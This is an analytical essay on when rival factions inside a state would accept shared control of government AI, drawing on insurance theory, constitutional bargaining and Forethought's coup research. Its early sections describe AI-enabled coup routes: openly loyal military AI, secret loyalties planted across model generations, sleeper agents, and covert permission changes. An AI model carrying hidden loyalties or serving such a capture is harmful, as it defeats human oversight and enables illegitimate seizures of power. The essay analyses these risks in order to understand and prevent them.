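# When rival factions accept shared control of state AI: uncertainty about who will win power

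## The choice that rival factions face over state AI

State AI is artificial intelligence that carries out government functions, above all military, police, intelligence and administrative work. People do most of this work today, and they can refuse orders. A government that gives the work to AI built to obey every order therefore gives great power to whoever commands it. Few ruling elites are united enough to agree on who that should be. Parties, ministries, generals and leaders' circles compete inside governments of every kind, and each has to decide whether to seek sole command of the AI or share control with its rivals through a collective body. That choice depends heavily on how each group expects to fare in future power struggles. A group that may be out of office in five years has more reason to want limits on the AI than a group sure of its position.

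Armed forces already use AI. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven Smart System (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). In June 2026 President Donald Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). So far such systems assist soldiers and officials more than they replace them, and the argument over who should command state AI is mostly about what happens if that changes.

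### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

Anyone who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI to behave, calls these people the "many hands" that a power grab requires. When enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Anthropic worries that AI could remove this check by doing their work. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of these hands and refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even if Anthropic asks.

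Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, describes how the check worked in Romania in December 1989. The dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered the security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protest spread across the country, and the army then refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial. According to the essay *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), the military ultimately decides whether a regime survives peaceful mass protest. The essay draws on a survey of forty such confrontations between 1946 and 2014.

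Regime insiders remove more dictators than popular uprisings do. Svolik compiled data on every authoritarian leader who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In the 303 cases where the manner of exit was clear, regime insiders removed 205 leaders and popular uprisings removed 32. Dictators rarely hold enough resources to rule alone, so they depend on allies, who can withhold their help or join a plot. This leverage is the ruling elite's main protection against their own leader. An army of obedient machines would end the leader's dependence on both conscripts who might refuse to shoot and generals who might defect.

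Established democracies also depend on soldiers refusing to help seize power. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same, which makes them very hard to recruit for a seizure of power. Nobody has settled what an automated force would do in their place. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

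### Three risk factors

The fullest account of how AI could remove the need for human cooperation is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, well beyond what existed at publication. The paper identifies three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. "Loyal" here means only that the system reliably carries out the wishes of one person or a small group.

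Open loyalty can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival power is rising. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey presidential orders, and there is no time for a long argument. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority. As a result, the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders, which gives the head of state the means to stage a coup, though he or she may have wanted only a responsive army.

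A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that runs it while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI company are the most likely to create one. An executive could first replace human researchers with obedient AI, then order that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to the military systems that the company's AI designs. The tampering may be several generations old by the time the army inspects what it is buying. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they have a chance to act, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged such deception basic and easy to discover. They expect it to become much harder to find, particularly for auditors whose own AI is weaker than the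 company's.

A coup would not require every AI system to be disloyal. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that the rest of the army has already accepted it. In the interview with AXRP, Davidson suggests that it could be enough for 10 per cent of AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters, provided the other 90 per cent default to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

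Exclusive access to AI is dangerous even if the army has automated nothing. If a handful of people control AI that can design weapons, break into networks and plan political campaigns better than anybody else, they can hack the state's forces, build their own, or outmanoeuvre their opponents within the law. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs and government centralisation could reduce the number of organisations that develop the best AI. Within those organisations, executives or senior officials could cite security to demand unrestricted use for themselves, while AI replaces the staff who would otherwise have shared access. Exclusive access also worsens the other two risks, because those who have it can give AI systems loyalties that nobody else can detect.

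All this rests on reasoning and invented scenarios, and its timing depends on how fast governments give AI real authority. Forethought notes that a successful coup leader could replace even close allies with AI, so backing the likely winner, often the safe course in an ordinary power struggle, might not protect a faction for long.

### Factions, shared control and capture

A faction is a group within a ruling elite that competes for control of the state, such as a party, a service branch, a ministry network, a leader's circle or an allied company. Under shared control, state AI acts only on the authority of a collective body, or of rules that no faction can change alone. Capture means that one faction gains exclusive command of state AI, openly or through hidden loyalties.

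In an electoral democracy, the obvious factions are the president's party and the opposition, and the state AI might be a force of autonomous drones. They could share control under a rule that Forethought proposes, which requires several senior officials to approve orders to large groups of such weapons and lets a court veto unlawful ones. Capture need not involve military force. In another Forethought scenario, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch, demands that it put presidential directives first with only minimal legal checks, and continues as officials resign and AI takes over their jobs. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a president might need to take few strongly illegal steps. Courts often defer to the executive on national security and take time to rule, and by then the result may be irreversible.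 This is one author's argument about incentives and legal habit, but it explains why an opposition party could not safely wait for a flagrant breach before objecting.

A one-party state has no legal opposition, so the rival factions are inside the party, such as the leader's circle and a network of officials around the security ministry. Suppose the state AI searches police files and camera footage and picks out people for arrest. Under shared control, it would open a file on a senior official only after a recorded vote by a committee of top leaders, such as China's Politburo Standing Committee, which has formal rules on membership and decision-making. The leader's circle could quietly capture the system by changing its permissions so that the leader's private office can give it orders directly. The other committee members might find out only when the system picked them out for arrest.

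### What a faction has to estimate

A governing party that has a new AI system for the police and faces an election in two years has three options. It can accept shared control, which limits its own use of the AI now and its successor's later. It can refuse, leave the AI under the command of whoever holds office, and hope to stay in office. Or it can attempt capture, so that the system keeps obeying the party even if it loses the election. Refusal is the easiest course because it requires no decision, but if the party loses, the opposition inherits the police AI with no limits on it.

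The party's choice depends on four estimates: how likely it is to win future contests, how badly it would suffer if it lost, how much it would give up by being bound, and whether the others will keep the bargain. Losing might mean a few years in opposition, prison, or permanent exclusion from power. Being bound would mean giving up everything it could have done in office with an unrestricted system. AI probably raises the stakes on both sides, since the same system that would ruin the loser makes victory more valuable, so its overall effect on the choice is far from obvious.

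Risk aversion is one reason to expect restraint. A risk-averse party prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with two great powers, each facing an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources or ending up with 1. The gamble averages about 5,000. If each side values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100, which is two tenfold steps above the bad outcome and two below the good one. Both sides should therefore prefer a certain 5,000. This result depends on the assumption about values, and a faction that cares only about total control would still gamble.

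A commitment problem can prevent or break a bargain that everybody wants. It arises when a party that later grows stronger would gain by breaking the deal, and the others know this now. Two factions may sincerely agree to share command of a system while they are equally strong. But if one of them runs the ministry that maintains the system, and learns over the years how to work around the other's veto, it will have less reason to keep the agreement, and the other faction can foresee this before signing. Scholars have studied the same problem in dictatorships. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) starts from the observation that dictators need power-sharing arrangements to survive in office, but that these arrangements are often not credible.

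### The positions and the open questions

According to insurance theory, which grew out of the study of constitutional courts, people in power create independent constraints because they may one day lose power and need protection. A related argument is that rivals can agree on fair rules most easily before anyone knows who will benefit from them. Forethought draws on this argument in claiming that even powerful leaders have an interest in preventing AI-enabled coups as long as they do not know who will be able to stage one. The opposing view is that state AI is so valuable that a faction that thinks its chances are good will race to capture it rather than accept constraints.

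Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that power-sharing in dictatorships ultimately survives because the ruler's allies can credibly threaten a rebellion, not because factions are uncertain who will win power. If they are right, factions could be very unsure of their prospects and still end up without shared control, because AI had removed their means of punishing a leader who cheats.

These camps disagree on four questions. Has uncertainty about future power produced lasting constraints? How long can factions stay unsure who will win as AI advances, and what happens if a victory could be permanent? Can anything make a faction keep its bargain once it is visibly winning? And when governments, companies and parties have fought over who controls AI, have they sought protection in case they lose, or raced to take control first?

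Hardly any of the research behind these positions deals with factions inside one state bargaining over AI, so applying it to them is largely inference. Insurance theory concerns courts, and the work on dictatorship concerns human allies. Much of the formal writing on AI and bargaining is about rival powers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for instance, models a race between the United States and China. The 2026 essay from Forethought also focuses on those two countries, though it says the reasoning could apply to companies, coalitions and groups. The inference is easier to defend for dictatorships than for democracies. Svolik stresses that a dictatorship has no independent authority able to enforce agreements among its leading figures, and sovereign states are in much the same position with one another. Factions in a democracy are already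 constrained by courts, elections and a professional army, so a bargain over AI has more support from the start and anyone trying to seize control has more to dismantle.

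## Insurance: why those who may lose power accept limits on it

The courts that restrain factions in a democracy are themselves hard to explain. A constitutional court can strike down a law that an elected parliament has passed, although the judges have no soldiers and the government pays their salaries. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, quotes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asks why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Answering that the constitution requires it only raises the question of why powerful people obey the constitution. Thomas Hobbes thought that a ruler who could repeal the laws could free himself from them whenever he liked.

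Politicians have still created such courts. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, counted sixty-six systems of judicial review that countries had adopted or revived since 1980. Judicial review is the power to overturn laws or government actions that conflict with the constitution. It may well make citizens safer. Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) describes how the experience of elected fascist governments persuaded many new democracies that even a legitimate majority should not be able to suppress basic liberties. But politicians draft constitutions, and citizens find it hard to organise and monitor them, so an explanation must show what the drafters gain from a court that can overrule them.

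### A hedge against losing office

Insurance theory grew out of Ramseyer's *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994), which compared Japan with the United States. Politicians discipline bureaucrats who obstruct their policies, and judges can obstruct policies just as well. Ramseyer argued that politicians nonetheless leave judges alone when they expect elections to continue and think they are likely to lose. A majority that controls the judges can do more while it governs, but if it loses an election, its opponents can use the same control against it.

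Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held a steady majority in parliament from 1955 to 1993 and could reasonably expect to keep winning, so it had little use for judges who might block its policies. American parties regularly lose power to each other. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, describe how this difference affected appointments to the two supreme courts. American presidents look for fairly young justices, who serve for life and can extend the party's influence while it is out of power. Japan's ruling party expected to choose the next justices as well, so it could appoint people in their early sixties, who had to retire at seventy and had little time to change their views.

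Ginsburg turned Ramseyer's argument into a general account of how politicians write constitutions. The drafters choose the institutions without knowing who will win the next election held under them. Drafters who expect to be in opposition want a court where they can challenge the government, even though it will also bind them if they win, while those who are confident of governing want few limits. On Ginsburg's account, drafters should choose judicial review when the chance of losing, multiplied by the average harm from losing, is greater than the harm from handing decisions to judges who may disagree with them.

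Ginsburg calls this the insurance model. Businesses sign some contracts only because they can insure against the risks. A court can similarly reassure parties that would otherwise be too afraid of defeat to agree to a constitutional bargain. A second chamber of parliament might also protect the losing side, but a court with a few judges costs much less to run. The protection does not have to be complete, just as people buy insurance even though insurers sometimes go bankrupt.

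Ginsburg argues that the court's protection can outlast the politicians who arranged it, even though a later government might try to abolish the court, because constitutions are hard to amend and manipulating a court is politically damaging. This argument also distinguishes the insurance model from an older theory by William Landes and Richard Posner, who argued that legislators keep courts independent so that interest groups can trust the laws they have bargained for. Critics objected that the next legislature can repeal an ordinary law whatever the judges think of it.

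The two theories also differ on whether a very large party should lead to a stronger or weaker court. It should lead to a stronger one if courts exist to make promises believable, because the small parties will demand protection before they sign anything. But if courts are insurance, the court should be weaker, because the large party expects to govern and wants few limits on its power. Ginsburg tested this on constitutional courts in eastern Europe. For a dispute over state AI, the insurance theory implies that a faction's current strength matters mainly because it affects how much power the faction expects to have later.

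### Power, policy and personal safety

Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguish three kinds of protection that a constitution can offer politicians who lose office: power, policy and personal safety.

Policy cover protects what a government has done. A party that has spent its term building a pension system may accept a court that blocks some of its own laws if the court will also make it harder for the next government to dismantle the pensions. Power cover protects the party's chance of returning to office. It matters when the winners might make an ordinary defeat permanent by changing the electoral rules, restricting the opposition press or extending their own terms. Personal cover protects former leaders from prosecution on political charges. A judge who depends on the government for promotion has good reason to convict its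 enemies, including those who appointed the judge.

Earlier work on insurance theory focused mostly on protecting policy. Epperly and Zeng (2025), in *The Demand for Insurance*, put personal safety first, since saving a pension law does little for someone in prison. They also regard personal safety as the minimum that a court must provide. Judges who will not protect opposition leaders from politically motivated trials are unlikely to be brave enough to defend the opposition's policies.

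### Chance, severity and premium

According to Epperly and Zeng, demand for this insurance depends on the chance of losing power, the severity of the loss, and the premium, which is what a government gives up by accepting limits on itself. Researchers had usually measured only the first, by looking at how close elections were. That leaves out a large part of any decision to insure. For example, footballers in top and lower leagues run similar risks of a career-ending injury, but those in the top leagues buy much bigger policies because they have much more income to lose.

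The severity of a loss varies in politics too. In 43 per cent of the yearly observations of democracies that Epperly and Zeng examined, at least one former post-war leader had gone to prison, gone into exile or been killed by opponents after leaving office. A president in such a country has more reason to want independent judges than a president whose predecessors all retired safely, even if their elections are equally close. The premium is much harder to measure. Governments sometimes welcome a ruling against them because it lets them drop an unpopular policy and blame the court, so counting their defeats in court would not measure the premium.

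A simple example shows how the three quantities fit together. Suppose a governing party assigns these values to its possible positions after the next election:

| | In power | Out of power |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on the government | 100 | 0 |
| Limits on whoever governs | 80 | 40 |

The premium is 20, the difference between governing freely and governing under limits. The protection is worth 40, the difference between facing a rival under limits and facing one without them. If the party's chance of losing is q, it can expect an average of 80(1 − q) + 40q, or 80 − 40q, with limits and 100 − 100q without them. Limits are the better choice when q is more than one third. A party with a 40 per cent chance of losing should therefore accept them, and a party with a 20 per cent chance should refuse.

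The threshold is always the premium divided by the sum of the premium and the protection, here 20 divided by 60. This differs slightly from Ginsburg's rule, which counts everything a party loses by being defeated. No constitution can prevent all of that loss. Even under a restrained rival, the party in the example gets only half of what it would have had in government, and a court cannot make up the difference. A party can therefore have little reason to want limits even when defeat would be extremely painful, if the limits would do little to soften it.

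### Why rivals go on obeying

A government that has accepted a court must decide whether to obey each time a judgment goes against it. It could defy the judges, collect the extra 20 and deal with the consequences later. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, explains why it might obey instead. In the paper's formal model, competing parties use the court to enforce restraint on each other over a long series of contests. Levinson gives an American illustration in which Democrats in office tolerate judges who protect Republican speech, on the tacit understanding that Republicans in office will tolerate judges who protect Democratic speech. The judges help by settling what counts as a violation, since each party could otherwise easily regard its own conduct as lawful and its opponent's as a breach.

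In Stephenson's model, this restraint lasts only if political competition is strong enough, the court's rulings are moderate enough, and the parties dislike risk and care enough about the future. The payoffs in the example help show why.

Competition matters because both sides have to want the court. With only two parties, one party's chance of losing is the other's chance of winning. If each accepts limits only when its chance of losing is more than one-third, both will accept only while each has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning. Outside that range, the stronger party does better without the court.

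Whether a government respects the court depends partly on its patience, because defiance brings an immediate gain but later losses. Suppose the two parties are evenly matched, and each averages 60 per term while both respect the court and 50 once neither does. A government that defies the court gains 20 this term and then loses an average of 10 in every later term. If it values each term two thirds as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 20, and it has no reason to prefer either course. A less patient government would defy the court. So would one whose leaders expected to retire soon and did not much care what happened to the party afterwards.

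A court that leans towards one side gives the other less reason to accept limits. If hostile judges reduced one party's value of governing under limits from 80 to 50, its premium would rise to 50 and its threshold to about 56 per cent, so in an even contest it would do better to refuse. Ginsburg notes that drafters are keener on judicial review when they expect the judges to be loyal to them, but Stephenson's condition implies that the more a faction packs the court with loyal judges, the less its rivals have to gain by obeying it.

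Stephenson and Ginsburg seem to disagree about whether parties must be risk-averse. Stephenson's account requires them to be sufficiently risk-averse, whereas Ginsburg says that the insurance model does not need risk aversion, and that even a party indifferent to risk may want a court if it will probably be out of power.

Both can be right, depending on what the limits do. In the example, they take 20 from the government and spare the opposition a loss of 40, so in an even contest even parties that are indifferent to risk gain on average. If the limits spared the opposition only 20, a party would gain on average only if its chance of losing were above one half. Two rivals cannot both be in that position, so at least one would gain nothing on average and would accept the deal only if it disliked the gamble enough. Risk aversion therefore matters most when a limit merely moves benefits from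 the winner to the loser, and less when unrestrained power would let the winner do great damage for a small gain.

### What a faction would buy from limits on AI

The theory's terms apply fairly directly to AI, although nobody designed it for that purpose. In the earlier example, the governing party has a new police AI and faces an election in two years. Accepting limits on the AI would protect the party from its own system after a defeat. Personal cover would mean that the AI could not open a file on a former minister without the consent of somebody outside the new government. Power cover would stop the winners from using it to follow opposition organisers or search for grounds to disqualify candidates. Policy cover would matter more for AI that runs the administration. Officials who dislike a new minister's plans can delay them for months, but an obedient AI would not. A party that wants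 its programmes to survive might therefore insist that major changes go through parliament before the AI carries them out.

In exchange, the party gives up the same uses while it governs. It could not have the system hunt for the source of an embarrassing leak on a minister's word alone. It would also lose time in an emergency while it waited for approval, and its opponents would learn from the oversight records what it had been asking the AI to do. These last two disadvantages could be large for a government that expects a war or an uprising.

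Several bodies could fill the court's role. A panel of judges might authorise searches, or a committee that includes the opposition might have to approve orders to a force of autonomous drones. In either case, the developers would also have to build the AI to refuse orders that lack approval. This could provide stronger protection than a court ruling, because the refusal would prevent the unauthorised act. A court usually rules after the government has acted, and then relies on officials to obey.

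The protection would also be easier to remove. Ginsburg's argument relies on constitutions being hard to amend, since amendment normally takes a public process that the opposition can see and fight. Changing an AI system's instructions might take a few engineers, and the opposition might not find out until the system was already working against it. Factions that wanted the protection to last would have to make the system similarly hard to change, for example by requiring technical staff from each side to agree before anybody retrains it. That would make the arrangement more expensive than Ginsburg's small court, since each faction would need its own experts who could understand the system well enough to check it.

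AI could make defeat much worse. In the original example, a party that lost to an unrestrained rival was left with 0. Suppose instead that a rival with unrestricted AI could imprison the party's leaders and keep the party out of office for good, an outcome the party values at −200. Refusing limits is now worth an average of 100 − 300q, while accepting them is still worth 80 − 40q. The party should therefore accept limits if its chance of losing is above one thirteenth, or about 8 per cent, rather than one third. This means that even a party that is 90 per cent sure of winning should accept limits, which it should have refused in the original example.

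The limits need not be reliable for this to work. If they had only an even chance of holding after a defeat, the party would face an average of −80 when out of power, halfway between 40 and −200. It should still accept limits if its chance of losing were above about 14 per cent. When the possible loss is bad enough, limits are worth accepting even though a new government might break them.

These low thresholds depend on AI making defeat worse without making victory more valuable. If unrestricted AI made governing without limits worth 320 instead of 100, the premium would be 240, equal to the protection, and the threshold would return to one half. Insurance theory does not settle which effect is larger, but it implies that a faction would have to weigh how much more it could do with the system without limits against how much of the damage from a hostile government those limits would prevent.

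### Buyers outside democracies

Autocrats can lose power too, usually to members of their own regime. In *The 'Case' for Independent Courts*, Davis (2025) extends insurance theory to them, arguing that leaders who see a higher risk of losing office become more willing to tolerate or create independent courts, as a safeguard against reprisals after they leave. Ginsburg, by contrast, wrote in 2002 that autocrats have no need for judicial review, because a ruler's uncertainty about the future comes from elections.

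By this reasoning, the senior officials around the leader of a one-party state might be the people most eager to limit AI. They have no elections to win, so they would care chiefly about protecting themselves. An official who controls the security ministry today could fall out of favour within a year and be arrested on the basis of files that the ministry's own AI compiled. A rule requiring a committee vote before AI is used this way would restrict that official now but might save him later. A leader whose position is safe has less to gain from such a rule.

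Leaders may also create oversight bodies for reasons other than this kind of bargain. Ramseyer and Rasmusen mention that politicians may want independent courts to catch misbehaving bureaucrats, since citizens who can sue will report abuses that ministers would otherwise miss. Levinson adds that a coalition with a secure hold on power can use judges to impose its policies on reluctant regions, or to take the blame for decisions it would rather avoid. Similarly, a leader who has no fear of losing might set up an AI inspectorate to make sure that ministries and local police use their systems as instructed. If the inspectorate cannot stop an order from the leader's own office, it offers the other factions no insurance, even if it looks independent to the officials it inspects.

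### An assumption about the odds

Every threshold above assumes that the party's chance of losing, q, is the same whether it accepts limits or refuses them. Ginsburg recognises that this is a simplification, since the rules that drafters choose partly determine how well they do in the next election. The simplification is often tolerable for a court. Dependent judges can help a government by disqualifying a candidate or upholding unfair electoral boundaries, but voters in an established democracy still decide most of the result.

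The insurance argument is harder to defend in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies. *Judges and Politicians*, a study of where judicial independence comes from, argues that stronger political competition makes courts in these regimes less independent. A weak government there needs obedient judges more than a strong one does, because it is more likely to lose power and can use the courts to avoid losing. An unrestricted police AI could help it far more than any judge, by identifying the opposition's organisers, donors and sources before the campaign began. Refusing limits would then reduce the governing party's chance of defeat, so a party that fears losing has a reason to capture the AI instead of accepting limits as insurance.

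## Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

In insurance theory, one side weighs its own prospects and decides whether protection is worth the limits it must accept. The second argument for shared control describes a bargain among rivals, none of whom yet commands the AI. Each gives up its chance of sole command if the others do the same. Uncertainty matters in both arguments, but a bargain needs the consent of every faction strong enough to wreck it, and the factions can adjust its terms. In the earlier example, a governing party with an 80 per cent chance of winning did better to refuse a fixed set of limits. In a bargain, its rival could offer it something extra, such as more seats on the committee that authorises the AI's work.

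### Imagined ignorance and real uncertainty

Economists and philosophers have long asked what rules people would choose if they did not know how the rules would affect them. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) imagined people choosing a social arrangement without knowing which position in it they would occupy. If they all try to maximise their expected utility, they will agree on the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the idea famous as the "veil of ignorance" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought that people would instead follow the maximin rule and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best.

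Suppose two parties are choosing between two sets of limits on a police AI. The looser set is worth 90 to whoever governs and 40 to the opposition, and the stricter set is worth 60 and 50. Someone with an even chance of governing would average 65 under the looser limits and 55 under the stricter ones, so Harsanyi's chooser would take the looser limits. Rawls's chooser would take the stricter ones, because they give the opposition, the worse-off side, 50 instead of 40.

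According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance know nothing of their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities or psychological dispositions. No real faction could know so little. A security ministry, for example, knows its own role, how many troops it has and who its enemies are.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had described a more realistic kind of ignorance in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People who choose a constitution know who they are, but they cannot predict which side they will be on in each of the many later decisions it will govern. Self-interest alone can then lead them to rules that suit people in many positions. In the police AI example, a party prefers the looser limits as long as it has more than a one in four chance of governing. Two parties could therefore agree on those limits even if everyone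 knew that one had a 70 per cent chance of winning.

Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), called this condition the veil of uncertainty. They argued that the more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for people to work out whether it will help or hurt them. For example, putting this year's drone force under the defence minister plainly favours that minister, but a thirty-year rule that every order to an autonomous force needs a signature from outside the governing party could end up protecting anyone.

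Factions may also be more uncertain about who will hold some kinds of power than others. Politicians often cannot tell whether they will be in office in ten years, but a company that builds the state's AI can be fairly sure it will still have its engineers. Factions may therefore agree easily on who can give the AI orders but argue for much longer about who builds and maintains it, because they can already see who would gain from each choice.

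### Writing constitutions during a stalemate

The political scientist Adam Przeworski applied this reasoning to countries leaving dictatorship. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), he argued that politicians who know little about their future strength will all choose institutions that "introduce checks and balances and maximize the political influence of minorities", because any of them might end up in the minority. Przeworski placed them behind the Rawlsian veil, but Brennan and Buchanan's term fits them better, since they know which party they belong to and are uncertain only about how it will do. They do reason as Rawls predicted, by guarding against the worst outcome.

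In *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, McFaul (2002) places this claim within a larger body of work on southern Europe and Latin America. Scholars of these regions had concluded that a dictatorship and its opponents were most likely to negotiate when they were about equally strong. Neither side could win by force, so both accepted their second-best outcome. Equal strength also left each side unsure how it would fare later, which made compromise more attractive. These scholars cared mostly about getting an agreement at all. Przeworski recalls in *Democratization Revisited* that their first concern was to stop the killing, and that critics later attacked them for neglecting long-term processes.

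The end of communism went differently. McFaul counted only eight liberal democracies by 2002 among the twenty-eight states that had abandoned it. Democracy was most secure where democrats had been clearly stronger than the old regime and had imposed the institutions they believed in. Where the two sides were evenly matched, the usual result was a long confrontation, as in Russia and Tajikistan. McFaul identified Moldova, and perhaps Mongolia, as possible cases of a negotiated transition between equals. He suspects that earlier scholars overestimated the benefits of stalemate because they had studied only the countries where democracy succeeded. Angola, for example, had been in stalemate for decades without a negotiated transition.

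These cases count against any simple rule that uncertainty leads rivals to share power. McFaul attributes part of the trouble to the parties fighting over things they could not easily split. An empire either survives or breaks up, and he saw few stable halfway points between a planned economy and a market one. Factions inside a ruling elite may find it easier to share power if they already agree on the country's borders and economic system and disagree mainly about which of them should be in charge.

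*Power Asymmetries and the Origins of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Corrales 2006) also studies the balance of power between governments and their opponents, using Venezuela since 1945, Latin America in the 1990s and the United States in 1787. Corrales argues that a self-enforcing constitution, one that all sides have their own reasons to obey, is most likely when the government is strong and the opposition only a little weaker. A much weaker opposition cannot make the government accept limits, so any constitution will give the president too much power. If the opposition is stronger, the government is unsure of its electoral future and avoids a deal. Insurance theory would predict the opposite, since such a government has the most to gain from protection.

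Corrales and Przeworski both expect evenly matched rivals to compromise, but for different reasons. Przeworski argues that politicians accept checks because they cannot predict who will need them. Corrales argues that the opposition gets checks because it is strong enough to demand them. Evenly matched rivals are usually also uncertain who will win, so a successful constitution written by such rivals is evidence for both explanations and doesn't show which is right.

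Corrales adds that a faction with few seats at the negotiations gains little from its strength in the country. Delegates to the American convention of 1787 gave each state an equal vote, which prevented the large states from simply outvoting the small ones. Even a fair allocation of seats leaves small parties with little leverage, and a deal that satisfies the government and its main opponent may offer them almost nothing. If the army and the leader's circle agreed on how to share military AI, they could easily neglect the police ministry, which would then have good reason to build its own system.

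Some broader evidence suggests that bargains among rivals are useful. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) examines constitutions that countries adopted or implemented under democracy between 1900 and 2015. It finds that inclusive agreements among elites helped liberal democracy most in a constitution's early years, when the balance of power among the groups that created it tends to remain stable.

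### What a deal is worth at different odds

A faction can calculate how much it should want a deal using a method from Forethought's 2026 essay on the United States and China. The essay assumes that, without a deal, one of the two countries will achieve a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost all future resources. The earlier example, with 10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser, covered only even odds, but the method works for any odds.

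Let p be the chance that the United States wins. Each side's utility is the logarithm, to base 10, of its resources. Winning is therefore worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the contest is worth an average of 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. Raising 10 to these powers converts them back into resources. The United States would be equally happy with the contest or with a guaranteed 10^(4p) units, and China with the contest or a guaranteed 10^(4(1 − p)). These amounts are their certainty equivalents, and neither side should accept less. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both have received their minimum:

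surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it should accept | Least the weaker side should accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, 98 per cent of the total is surplus, and the two sides could agree on almost any division. The surplus is still large when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, because a 10 per cent risk of ending up with one unit is very unattractive on a logarithmic scale. Both sides prefer an even split of 5,000 units each to the contest as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but only an unequal one. A side with a 99 per cent chance would insist on at least 91 per cent of the resources.

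The surplus also measures how much the two sides would together give up for a deal. Shared control wastes some of the total, for example by slowing decisions and requiring staff to check the other side's work. In this model, rivals at even odds should accept an arrangement that wastes almost everything, but if one side has a 99 per cent chance of winning, they should reject one that wastes more than about 9 per cent. Forethought also argues that the surplus can be expected to shrink as the likely winner becomes clearer, and this is its main reason for wanting early deals.

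These results depend heavily on risk aversion. If both sides valued each additional unit equally, a 90 per cent chance of 10,000 would be worth about 9,000 and a 10 per cent chance about 1,000, so they would gain nothing from a deal. Milder risk aversion gives results in between. In a smaller example, Forethought measures utility by the square root of resources. Under that assumption, the surplus in the great-power contest at even odds falls from 9,800 to about 4,900, and the stronger side accepts an even split only if its chance of winning is below about 70 per cent.

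It is hard to say which assumption suits a real government. A government that mainly wants safety and prosperity might get most of what it wants from its first thousand units and see little reason to gamble for the rest. One that wants to spread its ideology as widely as possible might value the last thousand as much as the first.

The model also requires the two sides to agree on each side's odds of winning. When they agree, a higher chance for one means a lower chance for the other, so their minimum demands fit within the total. If both are confident of winning, those demands can add up to more than there is to divide. Each side also has to expect the other to keep the deal. In a comment on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the essay, a reader objects that powerful parties have often broken such promises.

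### When the rivals belong to one state

Several features of Forethought's model change when the rivals are factions within one state, including how much the loser keeps. A party that loses an election in a settled democracy keeps its offices, its money and a good chance of returning. If the loser in the model kept 100 units instead of 1, the stronger side would accept an even split only if its chance of winning were no more than about 85 per cent. In a regime that imprisons or kills defeated officials, the loser might keep almost nothing. If the loser kept 0.01 units, the stronger side would accept an even split with up to about a 95 per cent chance of winning. These results fit the insurance argument that limits are more attractive when defeat is more dangerous.

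Factions would also find it harder than countries do to divide what they are bargaining over. Countries can split territory or resources in any proportion, but factions cannot split a single order to open fire. They could give one faction the army's AI and the other the police AI, but each would then have a force to use against its rival. They could require both factions to approve important orders, but might then fail to act in an emergency. A deal could also be unequal. For example, the stronger faction might get three of the five votes on a committee that directs the AI, while the weaker one gets a veto over any investigation of its own members.

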